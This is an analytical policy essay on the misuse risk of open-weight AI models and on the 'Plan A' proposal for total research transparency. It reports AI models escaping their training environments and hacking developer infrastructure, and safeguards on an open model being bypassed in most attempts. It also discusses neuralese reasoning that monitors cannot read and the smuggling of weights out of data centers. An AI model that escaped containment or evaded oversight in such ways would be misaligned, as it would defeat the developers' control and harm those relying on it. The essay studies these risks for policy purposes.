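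An open model can become more or less dangerous after release, even though its weights stay the same. People may write better software for running it, so it may be able to do more after a year than on the first day. But if the main risk is that it finds flaws in software, it may become less dangerous as companies repair those flaws. The developer has to guess at both effects before release.

Hardware limits who can misuse the largest models. Few criminals have the dozens of specialized chips that Kimi K3 needs, so most would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor them much as a closed developer does. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert similarly argues that critics of open models wrongly assume a download is enough, when an attacker also needs computing power and tools. But a criminal needs to find only one host that doesn't monitor its users, and a well-funded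 group can rent the chips and run the model itself.

### Marginal risk

A useful measure of an open model's danger is its *marginal risk*, which is the harm its release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary sources such as textbooks and search engines.

Suppose criminals break into 50 companies a year with existing tools, and a new open model would raise this to 60. The model's marginal risk is the 10 extra break-ins a year. If an older open model had already raised the number to 57, the new one would add only three. If companies used the new model to fix so much software that break-ins fell to 45, its marginal risk would be negative.

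A comparison of open and closed models has to use the closed versions that criminals can get. When the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, compared K3 with the best American models, they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse many of the same requests. An open model can therefore give criminals new abilities even if it is weaker than the best closed models.

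Judging each release by its marginal risk can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. If each new model raises the number of break-ins by 5%, every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, but after ten releases the number will have risen from 50 to 81.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Because others could retrain gpt-oss for harmful purposes, OpenAI did so first, making one version as good as it could at dangerous biology and another at hacking. Both still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. The biology version matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models, and it fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

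OpenAI released gpt-oss after deciding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts as new models come out, and that OpenAI set and applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. OpenAI's method is still good, because it retrains the model as a determined attacker might and tests what it can then do, instead of testing whether the original refuses harmful requests. But the findings depend on how well OpenAI did the retraining, and they apply only to models about as capable as gpt-oss.

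### Evidence on hacking

The best evidence concerns hacking, where testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. AISI's July comparison, which put open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, also measured cost. On short tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI warns that real costs may differ.

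Low prices matter because an attacker can try many targets and needs only a few successes. A full attempt at AISI's 32-step corporate network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $1,000 buys 11 attempts with Claude or 840 with V4 Pro. However, V4 Pro got less far into the network, and extra attempts don't help if a model always fails at the same step.

K3 was the first open-weight model in these tests to finish that attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six and seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had a way in. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route through it. The testers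 used K3 before its weights were released, with its safeguards still in place, but these did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Stronger open models followed quickly. Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The company published the weights within weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on software by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past Claude's.

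Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In separate tests, CAISI and the security company Irregular both judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. One, Doing Life, represents a small company that follows basic security advice. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, and weaker login methods are switched off (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro broke through the whole network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in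 two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model finished the hardest of the three networks.

| Test | Open model | Its result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step network (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3 | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Best two finished 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Building attacks on software (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | Succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 |
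| Multi-stage attacks (AsiaOne, on Irregular's tests) | GLM-5.3 | Finished 3 of 13 at least once | Leading models did better |
| Small company with basic security (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5 finished 2 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to show which of two models is better, and the difference between 50 and 56 successes could also be chance. The later tests do show that open models have reached roughly the level that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview in April. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July, but that people can now download a model much better at hacking than they could then.

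AISI also switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot sells it and refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal. In practice, a criminal in November had to choose between Kimi K3.1 Pro and a closed model with safeguards, so the marginal risk is larger than the nearly equal scores suggest.

### Evidence on biology

Researchers can't test a biological attack the way they test hacking. Instead, they can ask a model questions about biology or see whether it helps people do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

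*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group had access to AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble steps in virus research. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

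This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but the trial was too small to rule out a more modest effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

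The trial also doesn't show what later models can do. Open models trail closed ones by months, so by late 2026 anyone could download a model much more capable than those the participants used. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment had failed. Help with failed experiments seems especially relevant, since beginners have trouble working out what went wrong. But these are tests of written advice, and the mid-2025 models also did well on written tests without helping the novices much. The trial didn't include people with some training, who might get more out of good advice.

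Another gap is that nobody routinely tests open models for biological risk, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted when K3 came out. The one relevant result he found was in computational biology, where K3 did better than GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus. Moonshot had reported no safeguards for biology. The risk from open models is therefore much less certain in biology than in hacking, and could be negligible or very serious.

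### Safeguards that survive release

Users can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so some researchers try to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text with material on biological threats filtered out. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training. The resulting models knew little about biological threats and did as well as unfiltered models in other areas.

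The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models still resisted relearning it after training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. This is a big improvement for an open-weight model, because an attacker would have to assemble the missing material and pay for extensive training.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool, because it can still understand what it was never taught. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters each. K3 is about 400 times as large, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. A developer also has to decide to filter before it starts an expensive training run, so the method can't fix a model that already exists.

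Özcan and colleagues mention other approaches, such as removing selected knowledge from a finished model or building models to resist tampering. Critics have found that these either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on them and want developers of open models to spend far more on the problem.

Filtering works less well for hacking. Moonshot tried to keep hacking-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered version failed twice as many tasks, but it was still better than K3 and later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

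This is probably because hacking is mostly programming. Repairing a flaw in a program requires understanding how the program can go wrong, which is also most of what an attacker needs to know. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is easier to separate from the rest of biology, and easier still to separate from unrelated skills such as writing emails.

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably meets Moonshot's aim of not advancing the frontier of hacking ability, because stronger closed models exist. But a release that doesn't advance the frontier can still have a high marginal risk if the stronger models are closed and safeguarded and the new one isn't.

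### Do open models help defenders more?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft and others signed in July 2026, grants that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that open models still make people safer, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". It adds that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that if the world relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

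OpenAI and Google signed late, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, agreed that they strengthen competition and said the company had never asked for a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models, which US officials were reportedly considering, would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His greatest worry was an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States, and such a government could train a dangerous model in secret without publishing anything.

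The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while vaccines and other defenses would take years to develop and distribute, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program. Amodei wants each model, open or closed, to be tested before release to settle the question.

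A simple calculation shows what the signatories' argument requires. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts to break into companies each year and 5% succeed, for 50 break-ins. An open model makes attacks easier to attempt, and the number of attempts rises to 1,500. Defenders use the same model to repair their software, and the success rate falls to 4%. There are now 60 break-ins, so the release has done net harm even though each attempt is less likely to succeed. The release reduces break-ins only if defenders push the success rate below about 3.3%.

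They might manage that in some fields. A browser maker can scan its code, repair a flaw and send the repair to most users within days. But hospitals and water companies often run old software that nobody maintains, and they may not repair a known flaw for years. Moonshot argues that open models can help here because more organizations could afford to inspect neglected old systems. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it also launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Fasano and colleagues criticize GLM-5.3's safeguards but agree that the model can benefit defenders.

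But defenders can get a capable model without open weights. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. An open release would have given attackers the model at the same time. The weakness of such a program is that the developer picks the participants and may leave out a small hospital or a foreign government.

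Safeguards on closed models also hinder defenders. Mowshowitz mentions users who said K3 did a defensive task that both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had refused. Because a request to test one's own network looks much like a request to attack someone else's, filters strict enough to stop most attackers will also stop some defenders. Open models avoid this problem, and they let an organization examine confidential code without sending it to another company.

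The signatories' claim about research is stronger than their claim about attacks. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to a model's weights. But researchers can do much of it on models well behind the frontier. And when they develop a better safeguard for an open model, they can't install it on other people's copies, least of all those whose owners removed the original safeguards.

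In most fields, the effect of open release on malicious use probably depends on whether defenders have enough time to prepare. If open models trail closed ones by five months and defenders get the closed ones first, defenders have five months. That is plenty of time to repair a browser, but too little to replace a hospital's old equipment and far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine. The signatories' argument is therefore most persuasive for well-maintained software, while Amodei's is most persuasive for biology.

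### How much harm to expect

Lambert believes the harm would have been fairly minor even if Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos. According to 4o4-ai's summary, part of the reasoning is that closed models keep improving, so defenders may have something better by the time an open model reaches the level of Mythos. On this view, critics wrongly assume that the gap between open and closed models is fixed.

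Mowshowitz was more worried about K3, a weaker model. Shortly before its weights came out, Mowshowitz gave a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a serious mistake, and thought the most likely outcome was a modest rise in ordinary crime. Mowshowitz considered a model like Mythos far more dangerous because it could combine many separate hacking skills and act by itself on a large scale. Mowshowitz expected an open model to reach that level by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government stepped in. An open model did reach that level on AISI's December tests.

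Lambert's and Mowshowitz's forecasts for K3 are closer than they sound. Lambert is describing what will probably happen, and Mowshowitz would agree that it probably won't be terrible. But a 2% chance of a serious mistake matters if the harm would be large enough or if developers keep taking the risk. Ten releases with an independent 2% risk each would carry about an 18% chance of at least one serious mistake. The two do disagree about Mythos, largely over whether an attacker with such a model could do great damage before anyone repaired the flaws it found.

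Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe, as Epoch AI notes in its review of the evidence on Mythos. This shows that selling the public access to such a capability doesn't immediately lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about open models, because OpenAI could monitor and block GPT-5.5's users.

GLM-5.3 is a better test. The Donweb blog's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* reports that on 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models.

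The most alarming incidents of the summer were accidents rather than crimes. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI's models escaped their training environment, hacked the company's own infrastructure and then reached Hugging Face, over a period of weeks. Anthropic disclosed similar escapes from tests, and independent security researchers reported one by the open-weight Kimi K3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*. Such accidents can therefore happen with both closed and open models. Keeping the weights private did not prevent OpenAI's accident, but it made the models easier to shut down afterwards.

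A month or two without a serious attack is only mild evidence that open models are safe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that open models will cause a serious attack every three months on average or every three years. If two months pass without one, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 35%. If investigators can trace only half of such attacks to a model, it should fall only to about 42%. Tracing is likely to be hard, because a criminal who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, and a stolen database looks much the same whichever model helped to steal it.

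## Compulsory openness within an agreed slowdown

Developers now choose whether to publish their models' weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their best models private. Governments could instead require every developer to publish its weights. This rule would cover the leading laboratories, which have the most valuable secrets, and governments could combine it with limits on how fast any developer may advance.

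When disclosure is voluntary, developers decide what to leave out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, gave IBM 95 points and xAI 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the effects of their models after release. Developers of open models scored above average, but Stanford University (2025) warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. IBM and AI21 Labs were very transparent, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence, were "quite opaque".

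### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for compulsory openness is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The same nonprofit wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of a dangerous race to superintelligence. Vice President JD Vance read that forecast, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, as its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo stressed in a podcast interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

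In the scenario, the US and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. Companies then resume training under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use it to work on safety before going further. The paper doesn't recommend waiting much longer, because any such deal is expected to break down eventually.

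The two countries would decide which AI research to allow by showing each other their work and objecting to anything that looked dangerous. The AI Futures Project recommends letting everyone see the research, a policy it calls *total research transparency*.

### What companies would have to disclose

Under the rules in the project's supplement, *ai 2040 transparency plan*, frontier developers would have to publish nearly all their code, algorithms, experiments and training runs almost immediately. The weights would stay secret, along with some of the training data and training settings. Nobody, including the developers' own researchers, could look at these directly.

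Companies would still own their data centers, but would have to do research and serve customers in separate ones. Data centers that serve customers could run only approved models. Research data centers would log all activity, and anyone could request any non-secret part of the logs. A public database would keep a copy of everything that left these centers. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centers and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

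To make weights hard to steal, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, and users would bid for shares of that capacity. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a thief could copy them in 18 days using the whole connection, or in about five years by hiding them in 1% of the traffic. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that smuggling weights out over the network would take decades. That is true only if the models are much larger than K3 or the thief has very little of the connection. The limit therefore must be combined with monitoring, which is easier when everyone can inspect the outgoing data.

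Plan A would make Moonshot reveal much more about its methods than it does now, but would forbid it from publishing the weights of a frontier model. Séb Krier, who works at an AI laboratory, thought it was misleading to present such a plan as close to mandatory open source. The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the main benefit of open-source software is that users can check it for themselves, and that training code is much easier to check than a model's billions of weights. Weights are also more useful to criminals, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code.

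A commenter disagreed about checking models, arguing that many of the best techniques for examining a model need only its weights, and that it is hard to tell from training data whether a model will cheat on an unfamiliar task. The project's representative conceded that the reply had been somewhat misleading, because most of the training data would stay secret and only AI systems could audit it in full. Companies are already especially secretive about training data, so "total" transparency has a large gap. Outside researchers could partly make up for this by experimenting on the models inside the data centers.

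### Why shared methods could weaken the race

A laboratory looks for a better training method because it hopes to get ahead of its competitors and fears that one of them will find the method first. Compulsory publication would weaken both motives.

Suppose a method costs a laboratory $600 million to develop and earns it an extra $100 million a month until competitors adopt the method. If the laboratory can keep the method secret for a year, it earns $1.2 billion, a profit of $600 million. If it has to publish immediately and competitors need two months to adopt the method, it earns $200 million and loses $400 million. The research would then pay only if the advantage were worth more than $300 million a month. The laboratory also has less to fear from its competitors, since it can see what they are working on and use whatever they find.

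The AI Futures Project gives the example of "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, which lets people check it for signs of deception. Neuralese might make models more capable, but people could no longer read their reasoning. Many researchers would regret that, yet each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does. With total research transparency, each company could see that nobody else was seriously trying. A company that went ahead anyway would make its own models harder to monitor and would have to share any advantage at once.

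Gan's model of laboratories racing for a single prize supports this reasoning, because the laboratories in it slow down if all of them publish everything. But publication doesn't remove the whole advantage of being first. The inventor in the example still has two months to itself, and a laboratory close to superintelligence might think that is enough. According to one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a podcast host told Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, that publication could even attract researchers. Bostrom also gives this as the reason companies publish. The commenter says Dean found the point compelling and agreed that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation.

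### What would happen to profits

The AI Futures Project expects its policies to "dramatically cut AI company profits" in the short run, compared with an unrestrained race. A company could still sell access to its model, because nobody else would have the weights. But any competitor with enough chips could train a similar model, so the company could not charge much more than its rivals. The project still expects AI companies to gain more than anyone else from an economy transformed by AI.

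Krier objected that companies would have less reason to develop the remaining innovations. The project called this "a feature, not a bug", because it wants progress in algorithms to slow.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks past open releases sped up the frontier, but he thought the loss of financial reward would probably be the larger effect if governments made frontier developers publish, as in Plan A. This is a stronger version of Dean Ball's argument that open models deter investment. Mowshowitz offered no figures, but there is a good reason to expect the difference. When Moonshot publishes voluntarily, OpenAI can use Moonshot's methods while keeping its own secret. Under a general rule, OpenAI would have to publish its methods too, and could no longer earn much by improving them.

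Companies would look for advantages that they didn't have to share. Another commenter on the announcement expected them to invest in research that is useful only with private data or special hardware, and to argue about what counts as research. Plan A exempts some datasets, so companies might spend more on those. They would also have more reason to compete for chips, since a company keeps its chips even when it must publish its research. The plan deliberately lets computing power grow, so the ceiling on capability would have to stop the frontier from advancing, because a fall in spending on algorithms would not do so by itself.

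### Outsiders and hidden chips

Publishing methods helps everyone who wants to build a dangerous model, including governments outside the deal. The AI Futures Project relies on chip controls to keep most of them from using what they learn. Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, and all are in the US, China or countries that depend closely on one of those two. Inspectors would ensure that new chips went only to licensed data centers, where American and Chinese auditors could monitor their use. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks it could be ready in one or two years.

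The two governments would also have to find the chips that companies had already bought. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records would help to trace the rest. The project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of all the chips. It expects that a secret effort using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That estimate depends on how quickly methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system would take all of the world's present chips one year to develop. A project with 1.5% of them would need about 67 years. If better methods made the work ten times as efficient, it would need less than seven years, and if they made it a hundred times as efficient, eight months. (The chips would also have to last, and a commenter on the announcement thinks most fail after about five years.)

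The AI Futures Project wants regulators to hold back progress in algorithms so that most AI progress comes from more computing power. Inspectors can count chips, and governments can switch them off or destroy them, but they can't make people forget a better algorithm.

One commenter on the announcement thought this didn't go far enough, because researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The commenter would rather make it a serious crime to share advanced methods with anyone who lacks a security clearance, much as the US does with nuclear weapons research. This would slow research a great deal, which the commenter considered most of the benefit.

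Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn of any such discovery, since Chinese officials would work in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, and that either could then use it in secret. One author replied that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks, but was open to stricter rules if there was enough political support and a way to limit the harm. The disagreement is partly about how likely such a discovery is. A third commenter estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. If so, most published methods would do little for a small secret project, but a single exception could be enough.

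Most criminals could not afford to train a frontier model from published methods, but a commenter worried that new methods might make already downloaded open-weight models much more dangerous. This is a serious gap in the plan if a method improves an existing model with little extra training, since controls on large data centers would not prevent its use. Regulators could ask for a delay in publishing such methods, though the policy would then no longer require total transparency.

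### The case for letting everyone look

*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in Planned Obsolescence by a staff member at the evaluation group METR, describes outside scrutiny without such a rule. METR had spent months preparing a report on whether AI companies might lose control of their models. Because companies expected a clear reason for each question, METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make and design its questions to fit. It could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said that theirs did not), but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

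Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could remove anything they didn't want published. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they finally talked to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many considerations they had missed. In one exercise, only one employee had access to the confidential material and spent three weeks trying not to reveal any of it to a manager. A friend of the essay's author compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

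Openness would remove most of these obstacles. Scientists could investigate something unexpected without first explaining why it mattered. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check a company's research for it, and competitors' researchers would be well placed to notice violations. Regulators would not need to foresee every loophole, because outsiders could point out when a company followed the letter of a rule but ignored its purpose.

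The essay and the AI Futures Project both add that openness would make it harder to train secret loyalties into a model, for example to its developer or a government. This answers part of the worry that a slowdown would concentrate power. If methods are public and progress is slow, companies in other countries can also catch up, and customers can choose a model from a place they trust.

The METR staff member thought total research transparency was unlikely, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the US would surrender much of its lead over China. The essay's fallback is independent auditing by evaluators working inside the companies. But the author thought that even with the best auditors, the public would be less able to know whether it could trust powerful AI than under total transparency.

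This is good evidence that questionnaires are a poor way to investigate AI companies, but weaker evidence that everyone needs access. If METR's main problem was that companies chose what it saw, a law that let auditors see everything and consult other experts would solve much of it without publication.

### Would companies stop investing in safety?

If companies can't profit much from better algorithms, they may also see little reason to pay for better safety methods. Suppose a safety technique costs $100 million to develop and saves each of five companies $40 million. It is worth $200 million to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone, since each would rather wait for another to pay.

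Plan A reduces this problem by making safety a condition of going ahead. Companies would need a convincing *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough. Somebody would therefore have to do the research, though each company would still prefer a competitor to pay for it. Governments could fund it directly. The AI Futures Project also expects academics and nonprofits to do much more safety research, because they could experiment on the latest models. It accepts that this work will produce some new algorithms as a side effect.

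The project admits that total transparency could encourage "safety theater". A company may avoid testing whether its model lies if it can't keep an embarrassing result private. Under a more limited rule, it could share the result with auditors and other companies without alarming its customers. Outsiders could buy access to the model and run some of the tests themselves, but the company's researchers would often know best where to look for problems.

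### Who would decide what to ban?

Even after a method is published, governments must still decide whether companies may use it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work, and researchers around the world quickly notice. The method could be extremely valuable, but it would undermine safety cases, which rely on studying a model before people use it. Chinese regulators want to allow the method, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten each other, then agree to a ban.

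The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure. Governments usually sign agreements to make such disputes more predictable, and they would be reluctant to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would settle a disagreement. One of the proposal's authors replied that even openness followed by improvised bargaining would be better than the present situation, and welcomed suggestions for a better procedure. That may be true once a deal exists, but it doesn't address the objection that governments might refuse to sign.

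The same critique warns that auditors could tap almost all the computers that run AI, which would let governments see a great deal of private life if most business and politics came to depend on AI. Plan A allows some models to run without keeping records of what customers ask, but only on a small share of computing power. The author replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and even without its ban on open weights. Krier had made a similar objection. The project answered that the US government can already inspect data centers if it wants to, while Plan A would let the public see what officials see. But the public would see research, and officials could still misuse their access to customers' records, as they could without the plan.

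### If the deal fails

Publication can't be undone, so if the deal collapsed, each country would still know the other's secrets. Tom Davidson examines this danger in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, companies would publish new methods before regulators decided which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could then adopt all the banned methods at once.

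It would also have far more computing power than today. Davidson calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

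The proposed solution to this problem is "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would put almost all of its data centers in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other country. If either side cheated, the other could destroy its data centers.

Davidson doubts that this would work, since it might take days to detect cheating, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. A government might also decide not to act. If China destroyed America's data centers, it would lose its own in return. Both countries would probably also lose the factories and robots they had built up, which by then would be most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that keeps each side from attacking under nuclear deterrence would therefore keep China from punishing an American violation.

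China would gain the most from disclosure. Today it trails the US in both chips and algorithms. If the deal failed and both sides destroyed their data centers, China would again have only a tenth as many chips as the US, but it would keep the American algorithms. Davidson thinks China's strength in manufacturing might well help it win the race that followed, and considers that a very bad outcome. But Davidson believes Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination, and is sympathetic to the plan overall.

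Davidson leans toward a different order, in which governments first stop the growth of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly. They could add chips later if that seemed safer, whereas nobody would want to destroy valuable existing chips. But total research transparency would work badly under this plan, because it would give secret projects the methods on which all the progress depended.

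### Disclosure to inspectors or vetted researchers

The AI Futures Project considers two ways companies could open their research to inspectors without opening it to the public. Under *filtered transparency*, American and Chinese auditors would work inside the research data centers, and both governments would approve what the auditors published. Researchers could come and go. Under *algorithmic security*, researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not communicate with anyone outside, because people can memorize a good algorithm and take it with them.

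The project made rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each arrangement, and asked security experts to improve on them. The table applies these guesses to the earlier example, in which a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need 67 years if methods didn't improve. It assumes that the secret project discovers nothing itself, and that a 67% leak turns a hundredfold improvement into a 22-fold one (100 to the power of 0.67).

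| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Share that leaks | Time needed if methods improve 10-fold | If they improve 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 14 years | 3 years |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors | 47% | 23 years | 8 years |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors confined to the site | 14% | 48 years | 35 years |

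Secrecy adds a lot of time in this example, but so does slower research. Total transparency with a tenfold improvement helps a secret project less than filtered transparency with a hundredfold one. If publication discouraged research enough, it could make secret projects slower overall, even though more of each discovery leaked. If it didn't, and regulators failed to hold research back, publication would shorten the period of safety by several years.

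Inspection leaves companies with more reason to race than compulsory openness does. If only auditors can see a company's secrets, the company still profits from a better method and may try to persuade the auditors that the method is harmless. In the neuralese example, the company could not be sure that its competitors had given up, so it would have a reason to resume its own research. The slowdown would then depend on how well a small group of officials enforced it. But if a slowdown has to rely mainly on regulation anyway, as Dean accepted, losing openness's effect on incentives matters less than it first seems.

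A middle course is to give access to a wider group of vetted academics and rival companies. Rivals have the expertise to recognize a dangerous experiment and a reason to report it. But they have less reason to support rules that would restrict the whole industry, including themselves. A government could also choose experts who would tell it what it wanted to hear. Publication removes the need to choose who gets access, and lets courts, legislators and journalists check the regulators too.

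The AI Futures Project prefers publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. But one of its members, replying to a comment on the response to Krier, said that Plan A doesn't require total research transparency and is compatible with more limited disclosure. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly thinks verification and very strong transparency would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the plan imperfectly. Mowshowitz, who quotes Greenblatt in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doesn't endorse the plan as written but wants people to work on its details.

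Governments that are unsure could begin with inspectors who have full access and may consult vetted outsiders. They could publish more if the inspectors proved too few, too timid or too close to the companies. Starting with full publication and then retreating would be much harder, because each side would already have the other's methods. Starting with inspectors would also require less of the leading companies and the US government, which the AI Futures Project expects to oppose full publication.

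## How current policies affect speed and access

By December 2026, no government had adopted anything like Plan A, which would cap capability and require publication. The US Congress was considering bills to regulate frontier models in general, while other officials looked for ways to reduce the use of Chinese open-weight models. Either kind of policy can slow frontier development without limiting access to near-frontier capability, or the reverse.

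### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have drafted the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

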